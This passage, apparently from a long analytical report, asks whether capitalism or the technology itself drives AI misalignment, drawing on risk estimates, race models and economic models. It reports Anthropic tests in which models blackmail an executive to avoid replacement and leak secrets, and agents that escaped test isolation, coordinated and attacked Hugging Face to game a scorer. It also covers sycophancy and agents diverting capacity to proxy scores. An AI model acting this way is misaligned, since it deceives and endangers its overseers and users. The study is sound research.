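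This calculation is not evidence that a different economy would have such an effect, because the result follows from the assumed inputs. A pessimist about state rivalry could raise the probability for incentives to 90 percent and for failure after deployment to 75 percent, bringing the total to nearly 7 percent. The example shows how large a change in incentives would have to be to matter much, and how easily other uncertainties outweigh it. If the same proportional cut applied to Carlsmith's later total of 10 percent, about 4 percent would remain, which is not far below his original 2021 figure.

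The estimate in this example could be too high or too low. It keeps alignment difficulty at 40 percent, although weaker incentives ought to lower it. If it fell to 30, the total would be about 1.5 percent. But the product counts only the futures in which every premise is true. Carlsmith mentions that people might build misaligned agents out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Ignoring such cases overstates the benefit of any reform that works by weakening incentives.

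Under the premise about failure after deployment, *some* deployed agents seek power, and they could belong to anyone. Carlsmith argues that as more actors become able to build advanced agents, the chance that at least one is reckless goes up. The 50 and 40 percent figures therefore apply to a world in which nearly every capable developer has reformed. Reform in a single country would change the figures much less.

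An economy that invested less in AI would lower the feasibility figure, but partly by delaying AI past Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, and he says that later dates would raise his numbers. Delay is much more valuable if people use the time to learn how to control AI systems.

### Tests across developers

If economic pressure were the main source of misaligned goals, models from different kinds of developer should behave differently in the same test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in the same fictional office scenarios. They included two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and several whose weights anyone may download.

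Each model played an agent that handled a company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, it was instructed to serve American interests. It then read that the company's new management favoured a global outlook, that an executive would replace it that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. They ran each model 100 times. They also ran a version with the threat of replacement but no conflict over goals, and another in which the agent was safe from replacement but could leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goal.

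| Model | Developer | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% | 73% |
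| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Neither the country nor the company that developed a model explains the pattern. The two Chinese models' blackmail rates differ by 70 percentage points, and those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, differ by 65. Qwen3 rarely blackmailed anyone but leaked documents three times out of four. Llama never blackmailed anyone under the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, the models behaved properly, apart from a single leak by Llama in 100 runs.

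In one follow-up experiment, giving an AI public-spirited aims did not reliably make it safer. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, each at odds with the company's new direction, and counted how often it leaked documents. The goal in its instructions clearly affected the result. The model leaked in 60 percent of runs when its goal was to share AI's benefits globally, about as often as when its goal was to serve American interests (57 percent). It leaked in 18 percent of runs with the goal of collective welfare and in 20 percent with the goal of rapid AI deployment, which sounds like the most commercial of the eight. The lowest rate, 2 percent, came from putting ethical principles first.

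The study has serious limits. Anthropic's staff developed the scenarios by adjusting the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved, so the table isn't a fair ranking of developers, and other prompts might have made the models that look good here misbehave. The models had to choose between causing harm and failing, with the compromising facts placed conveniently side by side. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was a test. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments.

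The 2026 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used less contrived and less dramatic scenarios, and likewise found the fault it studied in models from both companies and a nonprofit. The two studies count against the idea that misaligned behaviour is limited to one company or country.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Unlike the fictional office scenarios, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real incident. At first, the motive appeared to be theft. The Decoder's news report *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described OpenAI's agents as breaking in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They reached a different view of the motive, published in METR's *Brief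 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. An error in the test gave many of them tasks that nobody could solve. These agents looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave messages for each other, and began to cooperate. About 1,200 took part in the exchange, and about 700 joined the attack on another company. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

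This is the boat race on a much larger scale, but it is not fully explained by each agent chasing its own score, because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were after money for OpenAI, and the company gained nothing from the attack. But people decided how many agents to run at once and how thoroughly to isolate them, and those choices could well reflect commercial haste, though METR's inquiry did not cover this.

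The inquiry had its own limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also admits it worried that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

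According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their closed test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR itself documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Comparing companies by the number of incidents would be a mistake, because a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will appear worse than one that doesn't.

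These incidents are consistent with the office tests, but together they can't settle whether the economic system matters. The companies share methods and suppliers, like the six developers compared earlier, and they also train on much of the same internet text. If sixteen models share a fault, it may come from the technology itself or from a recipe that commercial firms devised and everyone else copied. No frontier model comes from a noncommercial economy, so nobody can check which. Attributing the fault to the technology requires assuming that a different economy would have arrived at roughly the same recipe. I think that is likely for the broad approach, since training a system on whatever people can measure is an obvious thing to do under any owner, but this is a guess.

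### Does it matter who builds it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the risk does not depend on who builds the AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that modern AI is grown more than designed. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will want. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. They expect a superintelligent machine's wants to be equally hard to predict from its training. Few such wants would be best served by leaving humans in charge, the machine would be able to get its way, and humanity would have no second attempt. None of these steps depends on the builder's motives, nationality or legal form, so they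 call for a halt that binds every country.

In Carlsmith's terms, they treat alignment difficulty, failure after deployment and disempowerment as close to certain once somebody has built such a machine with present methods. Yudkowsky also distrusts multiplying the probabilities of many stages. He thinks people who do this tend to get too low a number, because they don't fully imagine the earlier stages having come true and they avoid probabilities near 100 percent. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously and redid his estimate with three premises. He again got about 5 percent, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

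Even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the economic system could matter because it affects whether anyone builds the machine at all. If we use Carlsmith's figures for feasibility and incentives and set every later step to 100 percent, the risk is 52 percent. Lowering the incentives figure from 80 to 50 percent reduces the risk to about 33 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they propose stopping everyone from building the machine.

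The best objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they are too confident about how hard safety is. If making an advanced agent safe took two more years of work after it was ready to use, a patient developer would end up with a safe agent and a hurried one would not, so it would matter a great deal who built it first. Who builds the agent is irrelevant only if safety is so easy that everybody achieves it or so hard that no realistic amount of care is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares need the second to be true. Carlsmith and the superforecasters treat even a weaker claim about difficulty as unsettled, giving it probabilities of 40 and 58 percent, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot.

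There is some evidence that care helps. In Anthropic's tests, plain instructions not to exploit people's private affairs or leak secrets cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 percent to 37, though they cut leaks only from 96 percent to 75. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such remedies work on systems too weak to get around them, and that what matters is the first system strong enough to do so. Tests on today's models can't refute this, because none of those models is strong enough. But if waiting a few years does turn out to be enough to make AI safe, the most cautious developer can't protect anyone by waiting alone, because the least patient developer decides when the first unsafe agent goes into use.

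## AI that escapes its developer's intent and AI that serves its developer too well

Extra years of testing only help fix faults that a developer wants to remove. A careful, unhurried developer can still release a system that hurts people if it intends the harm or accepts it as a side effect. Critics of capitalism usually have such systems in mind, while researchers who write about loss of control mostly mean systems that would horrify their developers. Both groups use the word "misaligned", but a reform that fixes one kind of failure may do nothing about the other.

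### Alignment with an operator and with society

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so the term includes the developer. Misalignment in the narrow sense is a failure of direct alignment. Owner-serving AI is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

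Direct alignment can fail when the operator works out what she wants, when she conveys it to the system, or when the system acts on it. In one example, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data because he wants to avoid bias. The program uses names, addresses and schools instead, and reproduces the bias of past hiring. This is a direct alignment failure because Ted wanted to avoid that bias. If he had not cared about it, the same program would have been directly aligned, and only the applicants would have had grounds to object.

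Social alignment is harder to define because members of a society disagree. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences always gives a complete and consistent ranking for the whole group, unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking. If nearly everyone prefers A to B and A to C but people split over B and C, a system violates social alignment only if it chooses B or C instead of A. By this standard, a system can harm someone without violating social alignment. For example, software that helps a firm win customers may ruin a competitor, but most societies allow firms to compete.

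### Would the developer pay to remove it?

The two failures can look identical from the outside, because the same software can do the same harm in both. Korinek and Balwit imagine Mark, who designs a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds out that it increases political polarisation. If he carries on, they class the case as a social failure. If he is dismayed, they class it as a direct failure, because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

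A developer can be dismayed by a system's behaviour yet unwilling to pay to remove it. A stricter test is therefore whether the developer would pay to have the behaviour removed if they knew what the system does, when it does it and what follows. If they would, the system is misaligned. If they would not, and the behaviour harms users or the public, the system is owner-serving. If Mark is dismayed by the feed but keeps it because it brings in advertising, his system is owner-serving.

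Whether a fault gets fixed also depends on how much the developer would pay to fix it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault costs the developer $2 million in lost customers and costs the public $50 million. If the repair costs $1 million, the developer will make it voluntarily. If it costs $10 million, the developer would like the fault gone but will leave it in place. The system then stays misaligned for an economic reason, and a large enough fine, or an owner who had to bear the public's losses, would change the outcome. Economic reform does much less where the developer would pay almost anything for a repair but doesn't know the fault exists, or where nobody knows how to repair it. Researchers who study loss of control worry most about these cases.

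A company may refuse to pay for a fix that would delay its product, even though it would gladly pay if its rivals had to do the same. The unfixed fault is misalignment, and it persists because of competition.

### Feeds, advertisements, opinions and censorship

A feed tuned for engagement may be a misaligned system while the company doesn't know what it does. Once the company finds out and decides to do nothing, the feed usually counts as serving its owner, even though the software hasn't changed.

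Advertising in a chatbot is normally what the owner wants, and it may harm nobody if the company labels it. But suppose a company rewards its chatbot for each sale, and the chatbot learns to tell customers that a sleeping pill is safe with alcohol. The company wants the persuasion but would pay to get rid of the lie, which could kill customers and bring lawsuits. The same training signal produced both, so the test has to apply to each behaviour separately, not to the whole system.

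A chatbot that repeats its owner's political opinions because the owner ordered it to is owner-serving. A model might also pick up the habit without orders, perhaps by inferring who made it and looking up that person's views. If the owner is pleased and the engineers are embarrassed, whether the model has escaped its developer's intent depends on who counts as the developer. The sensible choice is whoever has the authority to order a change.

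A Chinese chatbot that will not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 is following rules that its developer must obey. The developer might privately prefer to drop them if the state allowed it. But it trained the model to comply, so the model is not misaligned, and through the developer it serves the state. Korinek and Balwit's idea of social alignment is hard to apply here because its standard is what people generally agree on, and censorship makes that hard to find out, even if a censor would say that the model respects the nation's norms. If the model also refuses to give directions to a hotel near the square, that is ordinary misalignment, because the developer would want to fix it.

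### The flattering update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

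OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful individually but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI could have stopped the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet the release process had no test for it. The company followed the users' feedback and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

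The update was misaligned by this test, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy and the company withdrew the update within days, at some cost and embarrassment. But commercial motives helped to produce it. The company gave a measure of customer approval more influence in training, then let evidence that customers were pleased outweigh the experts' doubts. This could happen without a profit motive, since a public library with a chatbot would also want to know whether readers liked the answers, but a company competing for users has more reason to give their approval a heavy weight.

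Milder, everyday flattery has continued since the rollback. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. They found no significant increase in this tendency since 2024.

Whether flattery is profitable for developers depends on how much a model flatters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Some used a model that flattered about as much as commercial models do, and others used one modified not to flatter. People who used the flattering model were surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers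 about 9 percent higher and were more willing to use it again, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb the behaviour.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that flattered users the usual amount with one that flattered them much more, and participants liked the more flattering one slightly less. These results are compatible, because customers may want some flattery but no more than they already get. If so, the present level is close to what a profit-seeking company would choose, and the test would class everyday sycophancy that harms people as owner-serving.

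The evidence on harm is mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about investments, donations and other matters. The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but on average it moved people away from their initial leanings and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer, apparently because its useful information outweighed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group that did without AI, so their results show that a flattering adviser is worse than a franker one, but not that it is worse than having no adviser. Flattery may also do more damage in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment decision.

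### Schneier's two lists

In their August 2026 essay, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders sort complaints about AI into technology problems and capitalism problems. The technology problems include models that lack context, mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks. The capitalism problems include who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy, and whether it takes content and revenue from publishers. Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give her more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give her five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The outcome would depend on market incentives, not the software.

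This is close to Korinek and Balwit's distinction, and it works well for the doctor. It works less well for sycophancy, which Schneier and Sanders put on the technology list along with overconfident answers. They attribute it to developers who "choose" to train models that please users, which makes sycophancy sound like an incentive problem.

The flattery in the April 2025 update escaped its developer's intent: OpenAI did not want it and withdrew the update. Everyday flattery seems to belong with AI that serves its developer too well. Cheng and colleagues were able to produce a less flattering model for their experiment, so the technical obstacle cannot be very large, at least for conversations about personal conflicts. Developers lack a strong reason to make the change. But "capitalism" may be too narrow a label for this second category, because a ministry that judged its chatbot by citizens'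 satisfaction scores would have a similar reason to let it flatter them.

This classification matters because Schneier and Sanders base policy conclusions on it. They criticise proposals to pause AI research, halt data centre construction or have the federal government screen frontier models, because they think these treat social problems as technological ones. They would rather make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax and redistribute their profits, enforce antitrust law and give corporations duties to more than their majority shareholders. These are reasonable remedies for AI that serves its owners too well, but none of them would detect a system that was deceiving its own developer, which screening might.

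Schneier and Sanders don't discuss loss of control, and they count staying within guardrails among the things developers have improved. They wrote the essay a month after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Someone who thinks such incidents are minor can accept the essay's priorities, but if they are not minor, its technology list needs a more serious entry than stupid tricks.

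### Whether the word "alignment" hides questions of power

Other critics object to treating alignment as a technical problem. An article in The Conversation argues that this framing "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists should not be the ones to decide which risks and values count. On this view, talk of alignment presents AI companies as protecting the public from rogue machines, when they are themselves building systems that may do harm.

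The critics have a point about the language of alignment. Korinek and Balwit collect well-known definitions that refer to "our" values or "human interests" without saying whose. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is clearer, calling an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants, which could be something terrible.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) discusses a television cartoon about a superintelligent yogurt that gains power over the United States by solving its economic problems. He suggests that the yogurt stands for the elite who will own the AI, though most viewers take it to stand for AI itself. He describes what he regards as an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which machines do the work and the fighting. The elite then no longer depend on everybody else as workers or soldiers, and lose their reason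 to support public education or democratic institutions. Butterick also argues, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it "works as intended", without any malfunction or malicious user.

Together, these arguments challenge alignment research more seriously than a complaint about vocabulary does. Rulers and employers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Successful alignment would remove this check on power by giving owners machines that never refuse. Someone who holds this view can still accept that the technical problem is real, but would conclude that society should settle who controls AI before engineers learn how to make it obey.

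That conclusion is right if the alternative to obedient AI is merely unreliable AI, like today's chatbots, which no tyrant could depend on, but not if the alternative is a powerful system that nobody controls, because the public would then have no owner to vote out, sue or overthrow. The argument therefore depends on how likely loss of control is, which the critics who make it rarely estimate.

*Aligned to Whom* goes further and claims that the only question in alignment has always been whom the AI is aligned to. But that question assumes that the AI obeys somebody, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face served neither the public nor OpenAI.

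Some critics add that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and surveillance. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that this is an empirical claim with little evidence. He cites a preliminary study in which attention and resources for AI ethics appeared to grow during 2023, after warnings about extinction were widely reported, and an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support work on present harms. He calls neither conclusive. Even if he is right, he has answered only the charge of distraction, because the same few companies could go on making the decisions while present harms got more attention.

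### What a new owner would change

Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal case in which society has a complete and agreed set of preferences, and itself builds, runs and fully controls the AI. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, because society is the operator. Public ownership in this ideal form would end the conflict between the owner's interests and the public's, but society would still face the engineering problem that companies have now, which is how to get the AI to do what its owner wants.

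Even real public ownership might not end the conflict. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) responds to a proposal, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, to put the big AI laboratories into half-public ownership. It calls AI a weapon of class war, designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and argues that nationalisation would not change that. This is too sweeping, since a new owner could order different products. But a government that bought half the shares and left the managers with the same targets would probably get much the same AI. Korinek and Balwit warn that even an altruist who runs AI for society's benefit becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants and no democratic process can correct the mistake.

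Korinek and Balwit write that, until recently, governments regulated AI entirely through the people who operate it. That is enough only if the operators follow the rules and the systems follow the operators. A court order to switch off a harmful service achieves nothing if the company can't switch it off. Korinek and Balwit therefore want some rules to apply directly to AI systems, such as a requirement that lending software be unbiased. Such rules help when an inspector can check the software's behaviour, but much less when the software behaves differently under inspection.

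A defender of economic reform can reply that better aims are also easier to specify. A company may want its chatbot to be honest and respect users, but also to sell and to keep users coming back. Its training signals then conflict with its written rules, as the thumbs-up data conflicted with OpenAI's guidelines. An owner who wanted only good answers could train for those alone, and a system trained on consistent signals has fewer chances to learn the wrong aims.

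The reply is partly right. The sycophancy case shows that a commercially attractive signal can make a model worse by its developer's own standards, and an owner with less need to please customers would have less reason to use it. But OpenAI also found the signal useful for spotting bad answers, which any owner would want to do. Korinek and Balwit suggest that social alignment may be harder to attain than direct alignment, because a system's creator mainly wants the outcomes they desire and may treat the effect on society as an afterthought. A public-spirited owner would not have that reason to neglect society. But Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, which would make it hard for such an owner to say what the public wants. Public aims such as health or fairness are also harder to measure than revenue, so public trainers would need proxies of their own. Even a correct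 reward can teach the wrong goal, as the coin experiment showed.

A narrower version of the reply is more convincing. People who disagree about what makes a good society still agree on many things that nobody should do, and a list of prohibitions is easier to write than a full account of the public interest. Korinek and Balwit see human rights as working this way. A public owner might adopt such a list more willingly than a company whose profits the list threatened. The AI would still have to obey the list, though, and in Anthropic's office experiments plain prohibitions reduced leaks and blackmail without stopping them.

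## Whether a central planner would take less risk than a market

A public owner that shared everyone's interests would have one reason for caution that a company lacks, because it would count all the harm from an AI catastrophe. The company that built the system would bear only a small part of that harm, and the rest would be an externality. Economists judge how far a market goes wrong in such cases by comparing it with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare. The planner has no rivals and no elections to win, and it usually knows everything that the economist knows, so it does not describe any real government.

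### A cost that falls on others

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could gain $10 billion by releasing an AI agent a year early, but that skipping a year of tests would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so a social planner would wait. The company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it releases the agent.

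A government that cared only about its own citizens would fall in between. It would wait if its country would suffer a quarter of the damage, an expected loss of $12.5 billion, but go ahead if its country would suffer a tenth, an expected loss of $5 billion.

The usual remedy for an externality is to put a price on it, which a government can do without taking over the company. A $50 billion charge for early release would lead the company to make the same decision as the planner. The government would have to collect the charge in advance, because no company could pay for the disaster afterwards. It would also need a fair estimate of the chance of disaster, given here as 1 in 1,000, and nobody has one for AI.

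Developers can take too much risk even when the harm falls on them. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe development is slower and more expensive. In its main version, only the developers who cut corners bear the risk, and an extension adds harm to everyone else. The best-known model of an AI race also omits harm to the public.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

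A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability *1/n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

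*s = μ / (en)*

or at complete safety, if the formula gives a number above 1. So more teams and more enmity both mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because when skill matters a great deal, skimping on precautions gains a team little.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s − Δ*. Overtaking would be worth about *s − Δ* to it, while staying behind is worth *s(1 − e)*. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most *Δ/e*, so the leader chooses *s = Δ/e*. A leader with a very small lead therefore takes almost no precautions.

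The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2, meaning that capability varies over twice the range that safety does.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

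Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. If skill matters enough, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With *μ* = 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

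The finding about information holds for teams that have no agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree to pace their research, and assumes that rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. So visible progress may help firms keep an agreement, even though it may speed up a race between firms that have none.

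The teams in the race model need not be companies. The model describes them by their capabilities and their dislike of losing, and it includes no shareholders, customers or prices. Armstrong and colleagues discuss trust between "nations and groups" as a way to reduce enmity. In the model, two ministries with the same parameters would run the same risk as two firms. Hostile states might run a greater risk. The analysis covers enmity only up to *e* = 1, which excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Critch and Krueger warn that a military organisation in a race might use its AI in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

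In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut safety. This holds for a social planner in charge of every laboratory, a private monopoly or a merged international project, so the model supports ending the competition but not any particular owner for the remaining team. It also understates the risk from a lone team, because it assumes that the only drawback of precautions is lost speed, which doesn't matter to a team with no one to race. In reality, a monopoly might want its revenue sooner, and a ministry might have a deadline.

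### Agents inside firms

The race model is about what developers choose. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, instead looks at what partly misaligned AI agents choose once firms have put them to work. Events in his basic model happen in this order:

1. A firm hands its agent computing capacity *A*. The agent puts *a* into useful work and diverts *b* to an unauthorised task, so *A = a + b*.
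2. The firm hires workers to go with the useful capacity, and produces.
3. With probability *q*, a common loss destroys part of the output of every firm. The more capacity all the agents together divert, a total called *X*, the larger *q* becomes.

The unauthorised task earns the agent a proxy score, for example by passing a software test without delivering the software that the firm wanted. The owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent maximises

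*J = m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)*

Here *Π* is the firm's profit from the useful capacity, *m(X)* is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for the common loss, and *f(b)* is the proxy score. Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before. Pinter uses a logarithm, *f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀)*, in which *ψ* measures how much the agent cares about the score and *b₀* how slowly its interest fades. The agent keeps diverting until the next unit would cost as much expected profit as it adds to the score:

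*m(X)Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b)*

where *Πₐ* is the profit from one more unit of useful work.

Suppose *ψ* = 10, *b₀* = 1 and *Πₐ* = 2, and the agent has plenty of capacity. With no risk of a common loss, *m* is 1, the condition is *2 = 10/(1 + b)*, and the agent diverts 4 units. With a 40 percent chance of losing half of all output, *m* falls to 0.8, the condition becomes *1.6 = 10/(1 + b)*, and the agent diverts 5.25 units. It diverts more because the expected reward for useful work is smaller, while it gets its test score whether or not the loss occurs. If a common loss cut the score by the same proportion as profit, the extra 1.25 units of diversion would disappear.

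The example holds *Πₐ* fixed, but it would change in a whole economy. When many agents divert capacity, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers. The model assumes full employment, so wages fall until firms hire everyone. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so the agent gives up more profit with each unit it diverts. If *Πₐ* rose from 2 to 2.2 in the example, diversion would be about 4.7 units instead of 5.25. This market discipline on misaligned agents offsets only part of the extra diversion.

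Pinter also finds that if *ψ* is small enough, an agent with a misaligned objective never acts on it, because even the first unit of diversion loses more profit than it is worth. But the same agent may divert a great deal if the other agents do. If they make a common loss likely, profit is worth less to it, and pursuing the test score becomes the better choice. In one of Pinter's illustrations, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3 percent of capacity or about 87 percent. On his formula, the chance of a common loss is roughly 14 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. He chose the parameters to show that this can happen, and they are not estimates.

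A market may not be necessary for this discipline, which comes from the scarcity of useful AI work. Wages are one way for that scarcity to restrain agents. In one extension, firms commit to a workforce before the agents act and cannot change it afterwards. In a one-sector economy, this does not change the possible levels of diversion and output, because useful AI still becomes scarcer relative to the workers waiting to use it. A ministry that assigned each factory its workers in advance would presumably get the same restraint, as long as its agents cared about the factory's output as much as the agents in Pinter's model care about profit.

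### When a planner would build less AI, and when it would build more

Pinter next lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install, and compares their choice with a social planner's. The planner can change the amount of capacity, but it faces the same building costs as the owners and cannot order the agents to behave.

Each owner foresees what its own agent will do, but takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given, since one firm is too small to affect either. If all firms expand together, wages rise, so useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more of the new capacity. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which gives agents a further reason to divert. People also face a greater chance of losing income. A planner would account for these effects, so in a one-sector economy with some diversion it would build less than the market. In Pinter's numerical example,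 the market installs 1 unit of capacity and the planner about 0.86. If owners could prevent all diversion, the two would install the same amount.

This result holds only if the feedback between risk and diversion is weak enough to reach a stable level. An unstable outcome lies at about 35 percent, between the 3 percent and 87 percent outcomes. At that point, each increase in diversion raises the risk enough to cause an even larger increase, and a small increase in capacity would raise welfare. An economy is unlikely to stay there, so the exception matters little in practice.

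A more important exception appears when the economy has two sectors. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and people want to use them together. Device agents rarely divert capacity from useful work, while software agents divert a lot. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so useful work on it pays better, and software agents return some of their diverted capacity to that work.

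In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 61 percent of capacity in one sector and 0.25 percent in the other. A small addition of capacity to the first sector raises total diversion by about 63 percent of the amount added. A small addition to the second reduces total diversion by about 2 percent of the amount added, and raises welfare. The market therefore builds too much AI in the first sector and too little in the second. It no longer builds too little in the second if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

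Pinter checked 27 combinations of the agents' reward settings. Expanding the second sector raised welfare in 25 of them, but it reduced total diversion in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, people were better off even though the agents diverted more, because the gains in production outweighed the extra risk. A planner who maximises welfare therefore does not always minimise misbehaviour by AI.

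Planners could also pay for control. In Pinter's model, firms can buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't do its job. Adding verification without changing AI capacity does not always raise welfare, because it makes firms more productive, which raises wages and weakens the discipline on agents. But shifting a little spending from capacity to verification raises welfare when there is a shared risk. This is the paper's most practical result, and any authority able to influence both kinds of spending could act on it.

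### One controller over many firms

In another extension, one controller directs the agents of many firms, as an outside AI provider might. It adds up its clients' profits and its agents' proxy scores, and is large enough to affect both wages and the shared risk. Its size has opposing effects on its choices.

A large controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which gives it more reason to divert than a single firm's agent has. It also takes into account that diversion puts all its clients' profits at risk, which gives it less reason to divert.

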